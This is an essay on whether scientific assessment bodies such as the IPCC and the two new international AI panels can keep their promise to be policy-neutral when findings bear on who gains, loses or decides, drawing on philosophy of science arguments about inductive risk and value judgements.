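# Can scientific assessments of AI risk stay neutral on who benefits?

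## Scientific assessment bodies and what they promise about policy

A scientific assessment is a review of published research that governments commission from a group of experts, usually before deciding what to do about a shared problem. The experts judge how strong the evidence is and set out where researchers agree and differ, but they do no new research. The best-known assessment body is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two United Nations organisations set up in 1988. Since 2023 governments have started two more for artificial intelligence (AI), the International AI Safety Report (the AI Safety Report) and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN AI Panel).

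Assessment bodies promise governments that they will inform policy without recommending it. They usually describe their work as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". The IPCC (2024) explains in its fact sheet *What is the IPCC?* that its assessments may describe the risks of climate change and discuss the implications of various responses, but "do not tell policymakers what actions to take". Both AI bodies have adopted some version of this promise.

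A promise to stay neutral on policy is easy enough to keep when the subject is how fast a glacier melts. It is harder to keep on distributive questions, which concern who gains, loses, pays or decides, and AI raises many of these. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* of July 2026 found that some countries and groups of people bear more of the risk from AI than others, while relatively few develop it and receive the money it makes. This finding is not a recommendation, but it is hard to read without starting to think about what somebody ought to do.

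### Why governments want an assessment they can share

The UN AI Panel found that most governments, including those of many rich countries, lack the specialists to judge what the most advanced models can do, and that even government experts mainly see the test results that developers choose to show them. UN Secretary-General António Guterres argued for a common body on similar grounds when the General Assembly appointed the panel's members. According to the Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026), he said it would let all member states, whatever their technological capacity, engage "on an equal footing".

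Well-equipped governments have a different reason. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argues that AI products and the effects of accidents and misuse cross borders, so a country's own rules may fail to protect it from what happens elsewhere. Its government needs other governments, including competitors, to see the same danger, but its own scientists are badly placed to persuade them. An American account of the hazards of Chinese models would carry little weight in Beijing, and the reverse is also true. The paper therefore proposes an intergovernmental commission to build expert consensus on the risks and opportunities of advanced AI, citing the IPCC as a precedent.

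This partly explains the promise about policy. Governments that disagree about what to do can still endorse a common account of the facts if doing so commits them to nothing further. If the experts recommended policies, every government that disliked a recommendation would have a reason to attack the findings. Ho and colleagues named politicisation as one of the main challenges for the commission they had in mind.

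The UN AI Panel faced that challenge before its members had written anything. The UN General Assembly created the panel in August 2025 without a vote. Six months later the United States demanded a recorded vote on the 40 proposed members, and the Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026), the American representative called the panel and the annual AI forum the Assembly had created alongside it a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Other speakers welcomed the panel and made requests of it. China wanted it to treat capacity-building (helping countries acquire AI skills and infrastructure) as a "core issue". Uruguay, speaking for a large bloc of developing countries, wanted those countries to have a fair part in shaping AI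 governance. The United Kingdom asked for independence and for published rules on how the members would handle evidence and disagreement.

A promise not to prescribe policy therefore does not guarantee that everyone stays. This happened to the IPCC too, when the United States announced in January 2026 that it was withdrawing from more than 60 international organisations, including the IPCC. The IPCC answered that participation is voluntary and that its remaining work continues, with member governments still deciding by consensus.

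### The four bodies

The IPCC has 195 member governments. Hundreds of scientists write its reports as volunteers, and thousands more review the drafts. They work in three groups, which cover the physical science of climate change, its impacts and how people can adapt to them, and mitigation, which mostly means cutting emissions. A full round of reports takes five to seven years, and the current one should end in 2029. According to *Reports* (2022), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press volume on the IPCC, the physical science report grew from about 400 pages in 1990 to more than 1,500 in 2021. Officials therefore tend to rely on the Summary for Policymakers, which is roughly 30 pages long and which governments approve line by line in a meeting with the authors.

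The IPCC's early work included policy advice. For its first assessment, in 1990, the third working group assessed possible "response strategies". In 1991 a separate committee was set up to negotiate what became the UN climate convention, and the question of how to respond passed to the negotiators. That allowed the IPCC to "withdraw from the (explicit) advisory function", as the political scientist Tora Skodvin put it (quoted in the chapter *Reports*). The IPCC's promise not to prescribe policy therefore began partly as a division of labour. *Principles Governing IPCC Work* (IPCC 1998) later stated that IPCC reports "should be neutral with respect to policy". This sounds like a broader commitment than not prescribing policy, but it may or may not be one, since "neutral" has several senses.

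Other fields have copied the arrangement. INGSA (2023), an international network for government science advice, says the IPCC's success led to a similar body for biodiversity in 2012 and to calls for another on antimicrobial resistance.

The assessment panels of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that controls substances harmful to the ozone layer, are nearly as old as the IPCC. Article 6 requires the parties (the governments that have joined the treaty) to convene expert panels and to review the treaty's controls at least every four years. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel Primer* describes three panels. The Scientific Assessment Panel tracks the state of the ozone layer, the Environmental Effects Assessment Panel studies how ozone loss harms health and nature, and the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel looks at substitutes for the controlled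 substances.

The technology panel works closest to money and industry, and the parties have carefully limited its role. They nominate and appoint its roughly 18 to 22 members, aim to fill about half the places from developing countries, and bar members from taking instructions from governments or companies. Under the terms of reference in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXIV/8*, the panel "does not evaluate policy issues and does not recommend policy". The same paragraph allows it to present technical "recommendations when specifically requested", and the panel has often done so.

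The International AI Safety Report came out of the AI safety summit that the British government hosted at Bletchley Park in 2023. It covers general-purpose AI, which can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as writing text, producing images and generating computer code. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it. The first edition appeared in January 2025. The second, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), followed in February 2026, on a narrower range of risks. The secretariat comes from the UK AI Security Institute, which is part of the British government, and from Mila, a research institute in Quebec, and the Crown owns the copyright.

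Despite that British support, the writers had "full discretion" over the content, according to Bengio and colleagues. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to an advisory panel, which gave technical feedback but could not approve or block anything. The printed list of nominating countries includes China but not the United States. The writers promise that the report "does not make specific policy recommendations", which leaves a little room for general ones.

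The UN AI Panel is the newest of the AI efforts and, at least formally, the most global. Governments agreed to create it in the Global Digital Compact of 2024. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) set its membership at 40 experts, who serve for three years in a personal capacity, with no more than two of the same nationality or affiliation. The Secretary-General proposes the members after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. One co-chair must come from a developed country and one from a developing country. The co-chairs are Bengio, again, and the journalist Maria Ressa of the Philippines. The panel lists two members each from China and the United States, the most the rules allow, although the US government opposed the panel.

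The UN General Assembly asked the UN AI Panel for one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year and kept military AI out of the panel's remit. The members had only about three months between their first meeting and their preliminary report, which came out on 1 July 2026. In it, the panel describes its mandate as "strictly scientific, non-political" and thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and a private fund, Omidyar Network, for paying for the work. The United Nations (2026) expects a first comprehensive report in 2027.

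| Body | Who commissions | Who writes | Who approves | What it promises about policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Its 195 member governments | Hundreds of volunteer scientists | Governments: line by line for the Summary for Policymakers, as a whole for the full report | "policy-relevant but not policy prescriptive" |
| Montreal Protocol panels | The parties to the treaty | Scientists and technical experts; the parties appoint the technology panel | On the technology panel, the experts themselves by consensus | The technology panel "does not recommend policy" |
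| AI Safety Report | Governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit | An independent team of over 30, under the chair | The chair, who has ultimate responsibility; government nominees only comment | "does not make specific policy recommendations" |
| UN AI Panel | The UN General Assembly | 40 experts whom the Assembly appoints | The members, by broad consensus | "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" |

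The promises in the last column are nearly the same, but the arrangements behind them differ. Governments argue over every line of an IPCC summary, so they can't easily disown it afterwards. No government has endorsed the AI findings in that way, so the experts have more freedom to write what they think, but governments can also ignore the findings more easily.

Unlike the IPCC since 1991, the AI bodies also have no negotiation to hand policy questions to. An assessment body can stay out of policy decisions more easily when someone else is visibly making them. The UN AI Panel presents its findings to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the UN General Assembly set up to discuss cooperation and share experience, for at most two days a year. At the other extreme, the parties to the Montreal Protocol on ozone meet regularly to take binding decisions and can send the experts a question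 whenever they need an answer.

### How a finding about risk bears on who benefits

One example is a rule that limits access to powerful AI models. Developers of closed models keep them on their own computers and sell access. Developers of open-weight models release the trained parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training), which anyone can download, run and alter. The UN AI Panel finds that developers of closed models have the most scope to prevent misuse, though it judges even this "currently insufficient". It finds that developers of open-weight models have almost none, because users can train the safeguards away and nobody can recall a model after its release. Other researchers can check these findings about risk, which would be just as true if open release greatly benefited everyone.

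Suppose a government reads them and requires every model above some level of capability to stay on its developer's computers. The developer could then watch for misuse and cut off an attacker. But a company in Kenya that had adapted an open-weight model to read medical scans, and kept the patients' data on its own machines, would have to switch to a service that a foreign firm controls and can withdraw. That firm would probably be American or Chinese, since by the UN AI Panel's figures, institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025 and those in China 35, against 13 from the rest of the world. The rule would bring the firm customers and give it more control over who may use the technology and on what terms.

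The rule would not necessarily be bad for Kenya. The same panel found that countries of the global South are disproportionately vulnerable to the misuse of AI because they have less capacity to withstand it. A cyberattack using an unguarded model might therefore do the most damage in the places that gain most from open release. Researchers can at least try to measure the size of each effect. How to weigh a hospital's independence against another country's exposure to attack is a value judgment, which governments will make according to their own circumstances. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's information technology minister, wrote in a foreword to the report by Bengio and colleagues that "responsible openness" of AI models and "fair access to compute and data" are essential for India and the global South.

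The UN AI Panel recommends no such rule, though it forecasts that national security considerations "will likely restrict access to the most powerful models". Its table comparing types of model has one row for how well developers can prevent misuse and another for how much control outsiders get. If the panel had included only the row on misuse, every entry would still have been correct, but the table would have better supported the case for restrictions.

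So an assessment can avoid recommending anything and still help one side. This raises two questions. The first is whether its authors could prevent that by keeping findings about risk separate from questions of who gains, who loses and who decides. The second is what would be lost by trying, since an assessment that leaves out those questions may omit much of what governments need to know.

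## What "policy-neutral" can mean

The IPCC's full promise is that its reports are "policy-relevant and yet policy-neutral, never policy-prescriptive". "Neutral" is redundant here if it only means "not prescriptive". The IPCC hasn't spelled out what more it might mean, so readers will decide for themselves.

In *Neutrality, Relevance, Prescription, and the IPCC* (2017), the philosophers Joyce Havstad and Matthew Brown conclude that the IPCC's claim to neutrality is "extremely misleading". They argue that misunderstandings of it have harmed the IPCC's work and image, and they look for a meaning of "neutral" that would be defensible as a goal and fit what the IPCC does. On their account, the IPCC tells governments that something needs to be done and presents a range of possible responses, without telling them which to choose. That would make it neutral among responses to climate change, but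 not about whether to respond. A minister who thinks no response is needed would be right to feel that the IPCC had taken a side, and could accuse it of breaking its word. Havstad and Brown advise future advisory bodies to describe their aims more carefully, because the connotations of "neutrality" cause so much confusion.

Brown and Havstad argue in *The Disconnect Problem, Scientific Authority, and Climate Policy* that the IPCC has traditionally followed something like a "linear" model of advice, in which scientists supply the facts and politicians then add the values. But advising involves many choices that depend on values, and the model makes these hard to see, so whoever makes them can claim scientific authority for them. Brown and Havstad compare this to regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the agency meant to regulate it, and they think it has already happened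 at the IPCC to a worrying degree.

In *Toward institutional neutrality in climate change science*, Burgess argues that Americans have lost trust in scientific institutions partly because they see them as politicised, and that there is some truth in the charge. Burgess wants these institutions to stop taking official positions on contested questions about what ought to happen, unless their own basic functioning is at stake. Their scientists could still express strong views in public as individuals. This is compatible with much of what Havstad and Brown say. An institution could follow Burgess's advice and still mislead people if it called itself "neutral" and they took that to mean that its findings involved no values.

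### Four promises in one word

"Policy-neutral" can mean many things, even when applied to a single finding. For example, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes errors in the machine translation of Tigrinya, a language that 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Translation software has rendered "smallpox" as "syphilis" and, in a sentence telling patients what they have been given intravenously, "antibiotics" as "insecticides". A panel that wanted to report these errors neutrally would have to decide what neutrality requires.

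At a minimum, a policy-neutral assessment would recommend nothing. It would report the errors and leave health ministries to decide whether clinics may use the software. A large part of this promise's appeal is that anyone can check a text for words like "should", but some cases are borderline. The UN AI Panel concludes that AI systems "are not ready for use in high-stakes settings" unless someone has adapted, constrained and tested them for the language and culture in question. This is a finding about performance, but "ready" implies a standard, and a clinic manager would surely take it as advice.

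It can also be hard to tell who is speaking. In the United Nations press release announcing the panel's report, Secretary-General António Guterres urged leaders to act "without delay", and the panel's co-chair Maria Ressa said that the forces driving AI forward are "not the forces that will deliver its benefits". Burgess's distinction between an institution and its outspoken members would cover Ressa's remark if she had made it in a newspaper column, but it is harder to apply to a remark in the report's announcement.

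A panel could also promise to take no side among goals. Carrier (2021), in *What Does Good Science-Based Advice to Politics Look Like?*, accepts that social values are essential for deciding which questions matter and which evidence is relevant, but holds that choosing among those values is up to society. Carrier therefore recommends that advisers state the values as separate premises, without endorsing them, and work out several policy packages for different goals. They might tell one ministry that, if it cares most about preventing deaths from mistranslation, it should keep the translation software out of clinics until someone has tested it. They might tell another that, if it cares most about reaching patients who can't find a doctor who speaks their language, it could use the software now for booking appointments and find human interpreters for diagnosis.

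Both of these are recommendations of a sort, yet the advisers have sided with neither ministry. Advisers can also favour one side without recommending anything. A panel that counted translation errors, but not the patients who go untreated because nobody can translate for them, would tilt its report towards caution.

A much more demanding promise is to reach the findings without making any value judgements, which philosophers call the value-free ideal. Elliott's *Characterizing the Value-Free Ideal* quotes an influential definition from Heather Douglas, on which scientists' judgements in evaluating and accepting results are to be "as free as humanly possible of all social and ethical values". The definition covers only those judgements, so a researcher can study Tigrinya out of concern for its speakers without violating the ideal, provided that her concern doesn't influence what she counts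 as an error or how much evidence she asks for. According to Elliott, the dominant view among philosophers of science is that they should reject the ideal. One well-known argument against it is about inductive risk, the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a claim on incomplete evidence.

Finally, a company or government that complains about a finding that hurts its interests may want a report that affects no party's interests more than another's. No honest panel could provide this in the Tigrinya case. An accurate report of the errors would hurt whoever sells the software and help human interpreters, as well as any competitor that has tested its product on Tigrinya. Patients could gain if the ministry that reads the report pays for interpreters, or lose if it only bans the software.

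### Why careful wording does not even out the effects

None of the other promises would secure equal effects. An assessment that recommends nothing can still favour one side, as the case of open-weight models showed, and so can a single word. In *The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Pearce and Mahony recall that critics accused the IPCC of presenting forests in the global South as "empty" spaces available to absorb the North's carbon pollution. The word leaves out the people who live on or use the land, and makes it easier for a government or company in the North to see that land as a cheap alternative to cutting its own emissions.

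Taking no side among goals is not enough to make an assessment policy-neutral. In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments agreed to pursue efforts to limit global warming to 1.5 °C, and they invited the IPCC to report on how the world could do it. The IPCC didn't have to choose the goal, but in its 2018 report it presented many pathways to that goal and chose four as illustrations.

In *Part V* of De Pryck and Hulme's (2022) Cambridge volume on the IPCC, the sociologists Rolf Lidskog and Göran Sundqvist point out that many of the pathways relied on large investments in nuclear power and in removing carbon dioxide from the air. They expect readers to take this as support for those technologies. One removal method is to grow crops, burn them for energy and store the carbon dioxide underground. Nobody had tried it on a large scale, and Pearce and Mahony say it would require huge areas of land.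 Yet none of the pathways included a radical change to the economic and social order. They therefore included futures that suit people with a stake in carbon removal, but none that suit people who want a differently organised economy.

Researchers had done few studies of how to reach 1.5 °C, and the IPCC, which does no new research, could hardly assess pathways that nobody had modelled. The slant was still there, though this makes it easier to excuse.

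Even a finding that involves no value judgement can affect some people's interests more than others'. The finding that burning coal warms the planet is about as good an example of a value-free finding as any, and it is plainly worse for people who own coal mines than for people who build wind turbines. Lidskog and Sundqvist mention the many lobby groups that the fossil fuel industry has paid to look for weaknesses in IPCC reports, which an early study treated as indirect evidence of the IPCC's influence. If the findings affected nobody's interests, nobody would pay to attack them, but governments would have little reason to commission them either. So if "neutral" means affecting everyone equally, "policy-relevant and yet policy-neutral" is close to a contradiction.

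### Distributive facts, judgements and effects

An assessment body that wants to be fair about who benefits still has to choose what to include, and it needs to distinguish three things when it does. A distributive fact is about who gains, loses, pays or decides, such as which countries have most of the computing power. A distributive judgement is a view about whether such an arrangement is fair, or about who ought to have more. A distributive effect is how including or omitting a statement in a report affects someone's position.

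Facts and judgements are part of the text, so authors can find and edit them. The text's effects depend on who reads it and what they do with it. Even a finding with no distributive content can have distributive effects, as the Tigrinya errors do. A panel can avoid making a distributive judgement by deleting it. It can also delete a distributive fact, but the deletion will have effects too, as it did when governments removed emissions figures for income groups from an IPCC summary in 2014.

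According to the UN AI Panel's preliminary report, the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, China had 15% and the rest of the world had 10%. These figures show how computing power is distributed, and people who want opposite things can use them. A minister in Nairobi could cite them to ask for investment, and an official in Washington could cite them to argue that the American lead is worth protecting.

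Elsewhere the panel notes that current AI systems reflect only a limited range of languages and cultures and exclude much of the world's population. It then adds, "Proactive investment is needed." Investment is always needed for some purpose, and the purpose here rests on a distributive judgement that the people whom AI now leaves out ought to be included. The panel doesn't say here who ought to pay. It makes a similar point more carefully when it writes that inclusion "requires targeted investment, public data sets and benchmark initiatives". A government that didn't care about inclusion could accept this version, because it only states what inclusion would take. This is roughly what Carrier recommends.

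In its findings on the economy, the panel calls distribution "the unresolved core question". This is a value judgement about what matters most, though not a distributive judgement, because the panel doesn't say who should get what. The panel also reports that forecasts of AI's effect on the whole economy "span an order of magnitude", and a government that cared mainly about growth might well have called this the core question instead.

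The panel's remark about a Global Fund on AI is the hardest to classify. Guterres has proposed the fund to help developing countries improve their access to AI. He told a summit in New Delhi in February that its target was $3 billion, less than 1% of the annual revenue of a single technology company (United Nations, 2026). The panel observes that developing AI has become so expensive that countries may have to pool their resources, and that financing from several sources, including this fund, "may help".

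Taken literally, that sentence is a factual claim about a means to an end, so cautious that it could hardly be false. But a government that had received a request for money could reasonably read it as an endorsement. The panel names no other fund at this point, and the man who proposed this one also proposed the panel's members. This doesn't show that he influenced the wording, and the fund may or may not be a good idea.

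The panel also considers where AI developers, governments and scientists should talk to each other. It finds that existing venues, such as the AI summits and the industry-led Frontier Model Forum, are each "thematic, partial and ad hoc", and it describes a platform based at the United Nations as "one promising option" that would complement them. The choice of venue affects who decides, or at least who takes part in the discussion. "Promising" is a favourable judgement, though not quite a recommendation. But the United States had already accused the panel of overreaching the UN's mandate, so American officials could easily see its praise for a UN platform as taking a side.

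### Who wanted the IPCC to be neutral

The IPCC's promise to be policy-neutral goes back to a dispute about who decides climate policy. Several developing countries were uneasy that the IPCC's first assessment dealt with responses to climate change as well as the science. They worried that if the same body handled both, the countries that dominated climate science could dictate the terms of climate policy, since most of the participants came from the global North.

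According to Pearce and Mahony, many people in India distrusted the IPCC because they thought it might serve Western diplomatic power, and India was among the countries that wanted to take policy negotiation away from it. These worries help explain why the UN General Assembly created a separate committee for the negotiations in December 1990. The committee began work in early 1991.

So the promise came partly from scientists who wanted to keep politics out of their work, and partly in response to governments that expected to have little influence over what those scientists wrote. It gave those governments some protection against recommendations from a body they didn't trust, but less against its findings, since scientists from the North continued to dominate the IPCC. In 1995, five years after the split, the IPCC was in a new controversy over economic estimates that valued lives in the South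 less than lives in the North.

### The burning embers

The 1992 treaty committed governments to preventing "dangerous" human interference with the climate but didn't define "dangerous". Someone had to work out how much warming would be dangerous, and it wasn't obvious whether scientists should do it.

A chapter of the IPCC's third assessment, in 2001, included a diagram that people came to call the "burning embers". It had five upright bars, one for each of five reasons for concern, next to a scale of rising temperature. Each bar changed from white through yellow to red as the expected harm increased, with blurred transitions to show uncertainty. One bar was about distribution, meaning how unevenly the harm would fall. The diagram was meant to keep two kinds of judgement apart. Scientists would use their expertise to estimate what happened at each temperature, and governments would use the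 colours to decide for themselves what was dangerous.

Reviewers didn't think it had worked, but they disagreed about why. A reviewer for the US government objected to the suggestion that there was enough evidence to inform a judgement about danger, which seemed far too close to prescribing policy. Others complained that the diagram greatly understated how early dangerous impacts might begin.

The same thing happened with the next assessment, in 2007. An American reviewer found the whole chapter too normative and prescriptive, and in places almost "theological". A German reviewer wanted it to say much more about 2 °C of warming, which was emerging as a political target.

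The draft for the next assessment linked the diagram more closely to the political targets of 2 °C and 1.5 °C. But when governments met in 2014 to approve the summary, the United Kingdom, supported by Slovenia, proposed removing all the dotted lines from the diagram "so as to appear scientifically neutral".

The British proposal to remove the dotted line openly asked only for the appearance of neutrality. If neutrality means recommending nothing, the proposal is strange, because a dotted line on a chart doesn't recommend anything or change the colours behind it. But if the line marks a target, it helps readers see how much harm the target would allow. That would have been useful to small island states, which were pressing for 1.5 °C because they expected 2 °C to be disastrous for them. Removing the line would mostly change what readers noticed first, since anybody could still find 1.5 °C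 on the scale and read across.

Sociologists call this sort of dispute boundary work, Thomas Gieryn's term for the ways people draw and defend a line between science and what isn't science. Researchers used to think of it mainly as something scientists do to protect their authority and independence, but government representatives at the IPCC do it as well. The American and German reviewers of the embers chapter were both telling the authors how to do their job properly, but they had very different views of its limits. National habits may explain some of this, since disputes over technology in the two countries reveal different ideas of where science ends and politics begins. No international body has a definition of that boundary that all its members accept.

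Some boundaries can still be better than others. People can usually agree on whether a sentence tells a government what to do, even if they can't agree on whether a chart is too political. People can also object to a boundary because it hides something, as Brown and Havstad do when they complain that value-laden choices pass for pure science. The people who made the burning embers diagram tried to avoid this by consistently acknowledging that it involved value judgements. Some readers praised them for this, but others thought the acknowledgement made things worse, because they believed a policy-neutral body shouldn't make such judgements at all.

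## Whether a finding about risk can avoid value judgements

Some reviewers of the burning embers diagram believed that a policy-neutral body shouldn't make value judgements at all. This would be fair if scientists could reach findings about risk without making any. Many philosophers think they can't, for a reason Rudner (1953) gave in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* ("qua" means "in the role of").

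Rudner thought the existing arguments that science involves value judgements were weak. People had pointed out that scientists choose problems they care about and that they have prejudices. But choosing a problem comes before solving it, and a good scientist tries to keep prejudice out of the results. Rudner wanted to show that even an unprejudiced scientist working on a problem someone else had chosen would have to make value judgements.

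Rudner's argument starts from the fact that scientists accept some hypotheses and reject others. No amount of evidence verifies a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, in the ordinary ethical sense of "bad". Scientists therefore make ethical judgements as part of doing science, whether or not they notice.

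Rudner compared a drug that might contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with a batch of machine-stamped belt buckles that might be defective. If tests showed a 2% chance of a problem in both cases, a careful scientist could call the buckles sound but wouldn't call the drug safe. The evidence is equally strong, and only the consequences of a mistake differ. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project physicists had been that the first atomic bomb wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously considered how sure they needed to be before setting it off.

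Scientists rarely think of reporting a result as an ethical choice, partly because conventions decide for them how much evidence is enough. In many fields, they call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as striking less than 5% of the time. Rudner quoted a statistics textbook whose author admitted that there was "nothing sacred" about the usual levels. The convention spares scientists from weighing the consequences of error each time, but it applies the same standard of evidence to claims about poison as to claims about belt buckles.

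The philosopher Heather Douglas extended the argument in 2000, using research on whether chemicals called dioxins cause cancer. Scientists in that field had to interpret ambiguous data and choose between a model in which small doses are harmless and one in which any dose carries some risk. They made both choices before drawing a conclusion, and either choice could lead to a false alarm or a missed danger. If they wrongly found dioxins dangerous, regulators would shut down useful businesses, and if they wrongly found them safe, the public would go on being exposed. Douglas added that because people act on what scientists tell them, scientists have a duty to consider what will happen if they are wrong. On this view, they should do so even if they could avoid it.

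There are good reasons to resist this conclusion. Douglas recounts in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* that philosophers once hoped to hold science above the "brutal cultural differences" of the 1930s and 1940s. They accepted that values might influence how a scientist came up with an idea, but wanted reason and evidence alone to decide whether it was justified. There is also a democratic worry that if experts' values shape findings that governments act on, a handful of experts are helping to set goals that voters never gave them the authority to set.

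### Whose losses set the threshold

A simple example shows how much can depend on the experts' values. A town takes its water from a river below a factory, and a scientific adviser has to decide whether to warn residents that a chemical in the water is harmful. A false alarm would cost the factory $1 million for unneeded filters. A missed danger would make residents ill and do $19 million of harm, after subtracting the price of the filters that would have prevented it.

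Call the cost of a false alarm C, the cost of a missed danger L, and the probability that the chemical is harmful p. If the adviser warns the town, the expected cost of being wrong is (1 − p) × C. If the adviser stays silent, it is p × L. Warning is the better choice when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, which is the same as saying:

p > C / (C + L)

With C at 1 and L at 19, the adviser should warn the town if the probability of harm is above 1/20, or 5%. A second adviser might count the harm to the town at half as much, because the damage estimate is based on lost wages and wages there are low. L is then 9.5, and the threshold rises to 1/10.5, or about 9.5%. If the evidence puts the probability at 7%, the first adviser will warn the town and the second won't, even though they agree completely about the chemistry.

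| Whose losses the adviser counts | C | L | Warn if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's, in full | 1 | 19 | 5% |
| The factory's in full, the town's at half | 1 | 9.5 | about 9.5% |
| Only the factory's | 1 | 0 | 100% (never warn) |
| Only the town's | 0 | 19 | 0% (always warn) |

The thresholds vary so much because C and L fall on different people. The factory pays for a false alarm and the town pays for a missed danger, so each has a reason to want a different standard of proof. An adviser who adds up the dollars is still making a value judgement, that a dollar matters equally whoever loses it. That judgement may be sensible, but chemistry can't justify it. *Beyond decisional autonomy towards distributive epistemic justice* (Elabbar, 2023) treats the role of values in scientific assessments as a question of distributive justice, and that question is hard to avoid when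 setting a threshold.

### Leaving the decision to someone else

The obvious reply is that the adviser should just tell the town council "7%". The philosopher Richard Jeffrey made this reply to Rudner in 1956, arguing that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can assign probabilities and let other people decide what to do. Jeffrey also pointed out that a single finding may inform many decisions, so there is often no single answer to how serious an error would be. An error about whether a batch of buckles is sound, for example, is more serious if the buckles will fasten parachutes than if they will hold up trousers.

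An assessment body has a strong case for reporting probabilities and leaving the choice of threshold to governments. Any threshold the IPCC chose would suit some of its member governments much better than others. If it reports a probability, a low-lying island and an oil exporter can each apply their own threshold.

Rudner anticipated the objection. He wrote that to report a probability of 7% is to accept the hypothesis that it is 7%, which again requires deciding that the evidence is strong enough. This reply seems a little hasty. If the true figure is 8%, the council will hardly have been misled, and the adviser can say "about 7%" without thinking about ethics. The reply is more convincing when the estimate is poor. If different methods give anything from 0.5% to 30%, the adviser has to choose between reporting a central figure and reporting the whole range, and that choice could easily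 change what the council does.

Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed, but defends its conclusion by looking at how advisers have to communicate their results. An adviser has to express private uncertainty in terms that policymakers can use, even when none of the available terms quite matches it.

The IPCC is a good test because it has worked hard to define its terms for uncertainty. Jessica O'Reilly describes its two scales in *Processes*, part of De Pryck and Hulme's (2022) volume on the IPCC. IPCC authors rate their confidence in a finding from "very low" to "very high", based on how much evidence there is and how far experts agree. Where they can quantify their uncertainty, they also use a likelihood scale, on which "very likely" means a probability of at least 90%, "likely" at least 66%, and "very unlikely"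 at most 10%.

The difficulty comes when an estimate straddles the boundary between two terms. A team might think the probability of some harm is between 60% and 75%. They could write "likely" and risk overstating the danger, or write "more likely than not", which is safe but would be equally true of a probability of 51%. Always choosing the weaker term would tend to understate harms, to the disadvantage of whoever suffers them.

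The two scales can also apply to the same sentence. In 2013 the IPCC judged it very unlikely that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the planet by more than 6 °C, and gave this judgement medium confidence. It reported a probability and then rated how far to trust it, much as Rudner said scientists would have to. Researchers interviewed people who wrote that assessment and found that they used the scales in different ways, and that some treated the two as interchangeable.

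None of this proves that the authors' *values* decided anything. An arbitrary choice isn't necessarily a value judgement, and a team that tossed a coin to choose between two phrases would express no view about who ought to bear the risk. Douglas could answer that tossing a coin is irresponsible when people may be hurt, which seems right. But one can agree that the authors shouldn't choose that way and still doubt that values usually make much difference to their estimates.

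The size of the effect matters. The philosopher Eric Winsberg has argued that social values unavoidably influence the probabilities that scientists get from climate models. Parker thinks that this exaggerates their influence on estimates of uncertainty, but also finds a more traditional challenge to the value-free ideal "tailor-made for the climate context". The ideal may allow for some influence. *Inductive risk*, an article on whether Rudner's argument refutes the ideal, defines it as the aim of avoiding significant value judgements "as much as possible". By that definition, a scientist who has to make some value judgements can still pursue the ideal by making fewer of them. An adviser who reports 7% to the council is still influenced by some values, but avoids the biggest and most political judgement, which is how to weigh the factory against the town.

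### Hedging until nothing is in doubt

Jeffrey's advice is less helpful when nobody can give a sensible probability. In 2013 Gregor Betz, a philosopher who defends the value-free ideal partly on democratic grounds, suggested that scientists can instead weaken a claim until it is beyond reasonable doubt. They can give a range, show the results of several models, or say only that something is possible or that it follows from a certain assumption. Betz wants the finding to be as secure as "coal burns" or "Africa is larger than Australia". Philosophers can imagine ways for these claims to be false, but ministers don't need to consider those possibilities.

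In the river case, the adviser could tell the council that the chemical harms rats at high doses and that no study has shown or ruled out harm to people at the levels in the water. If all of this is well established, the adviser can say it without first deciding how much the town's health is worth.

Betz's main example was the IPCC's guidance to its authors, which distinguishes six levels of understanding. If scientists understand a process poorly, the authors should simply report that. They should give a full probability distribution only if the evidence supports one. Betz used the guidance to show how scientists could adjust what they say to what they know, but he didn't claim that the IPCC always follows it.

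Critics have replied that claims as certain as "coal burns" are often too weak to be useful. A scientist could be almost sure that the average temperature will change by between −5 °C and +15 °C over the next century, but a government could do nothing with that. Betz could fairly answer that if this is all anybody knows, scientists should tell the government so. But scientists usually know more than that, though with less certainty. An adviser who reported only near-certain claims would have to leave out many findings that are probably true and that people would want to hear.

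Douglas objects that somebody still has to decide when a claim is secure enough, because judging that some uncertainty doesn't matter "is always a moral judgment". I think "always" is too strong for claims like the one about coal, but more plausible for the findings that assessment bodies get asked about.

Stephen John, another philosopher, replied to Betz in 2015 that the IPCC doesn't meet this standard and still has to translate what its authors believe into public claims. John looked for a different defence of its practice, which resembles how criminal courts work. Jurors should convict only if they have no reasonable doubt, without considering what would happen to the particular defendant, though society had moral reasons for choosing that standard. Scientists who advise a public with many different values might likewise stick to one high standard of proof and leave consequences out of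 each decision. This would make them more predictable and stop them from quietly adjusting the evidence to suit their politics. But just as a court that demands strong proof lets some guilty people go, an assessment body that demands strong proof of harm will miss some dangers, and the people exposed to them may be harmed.

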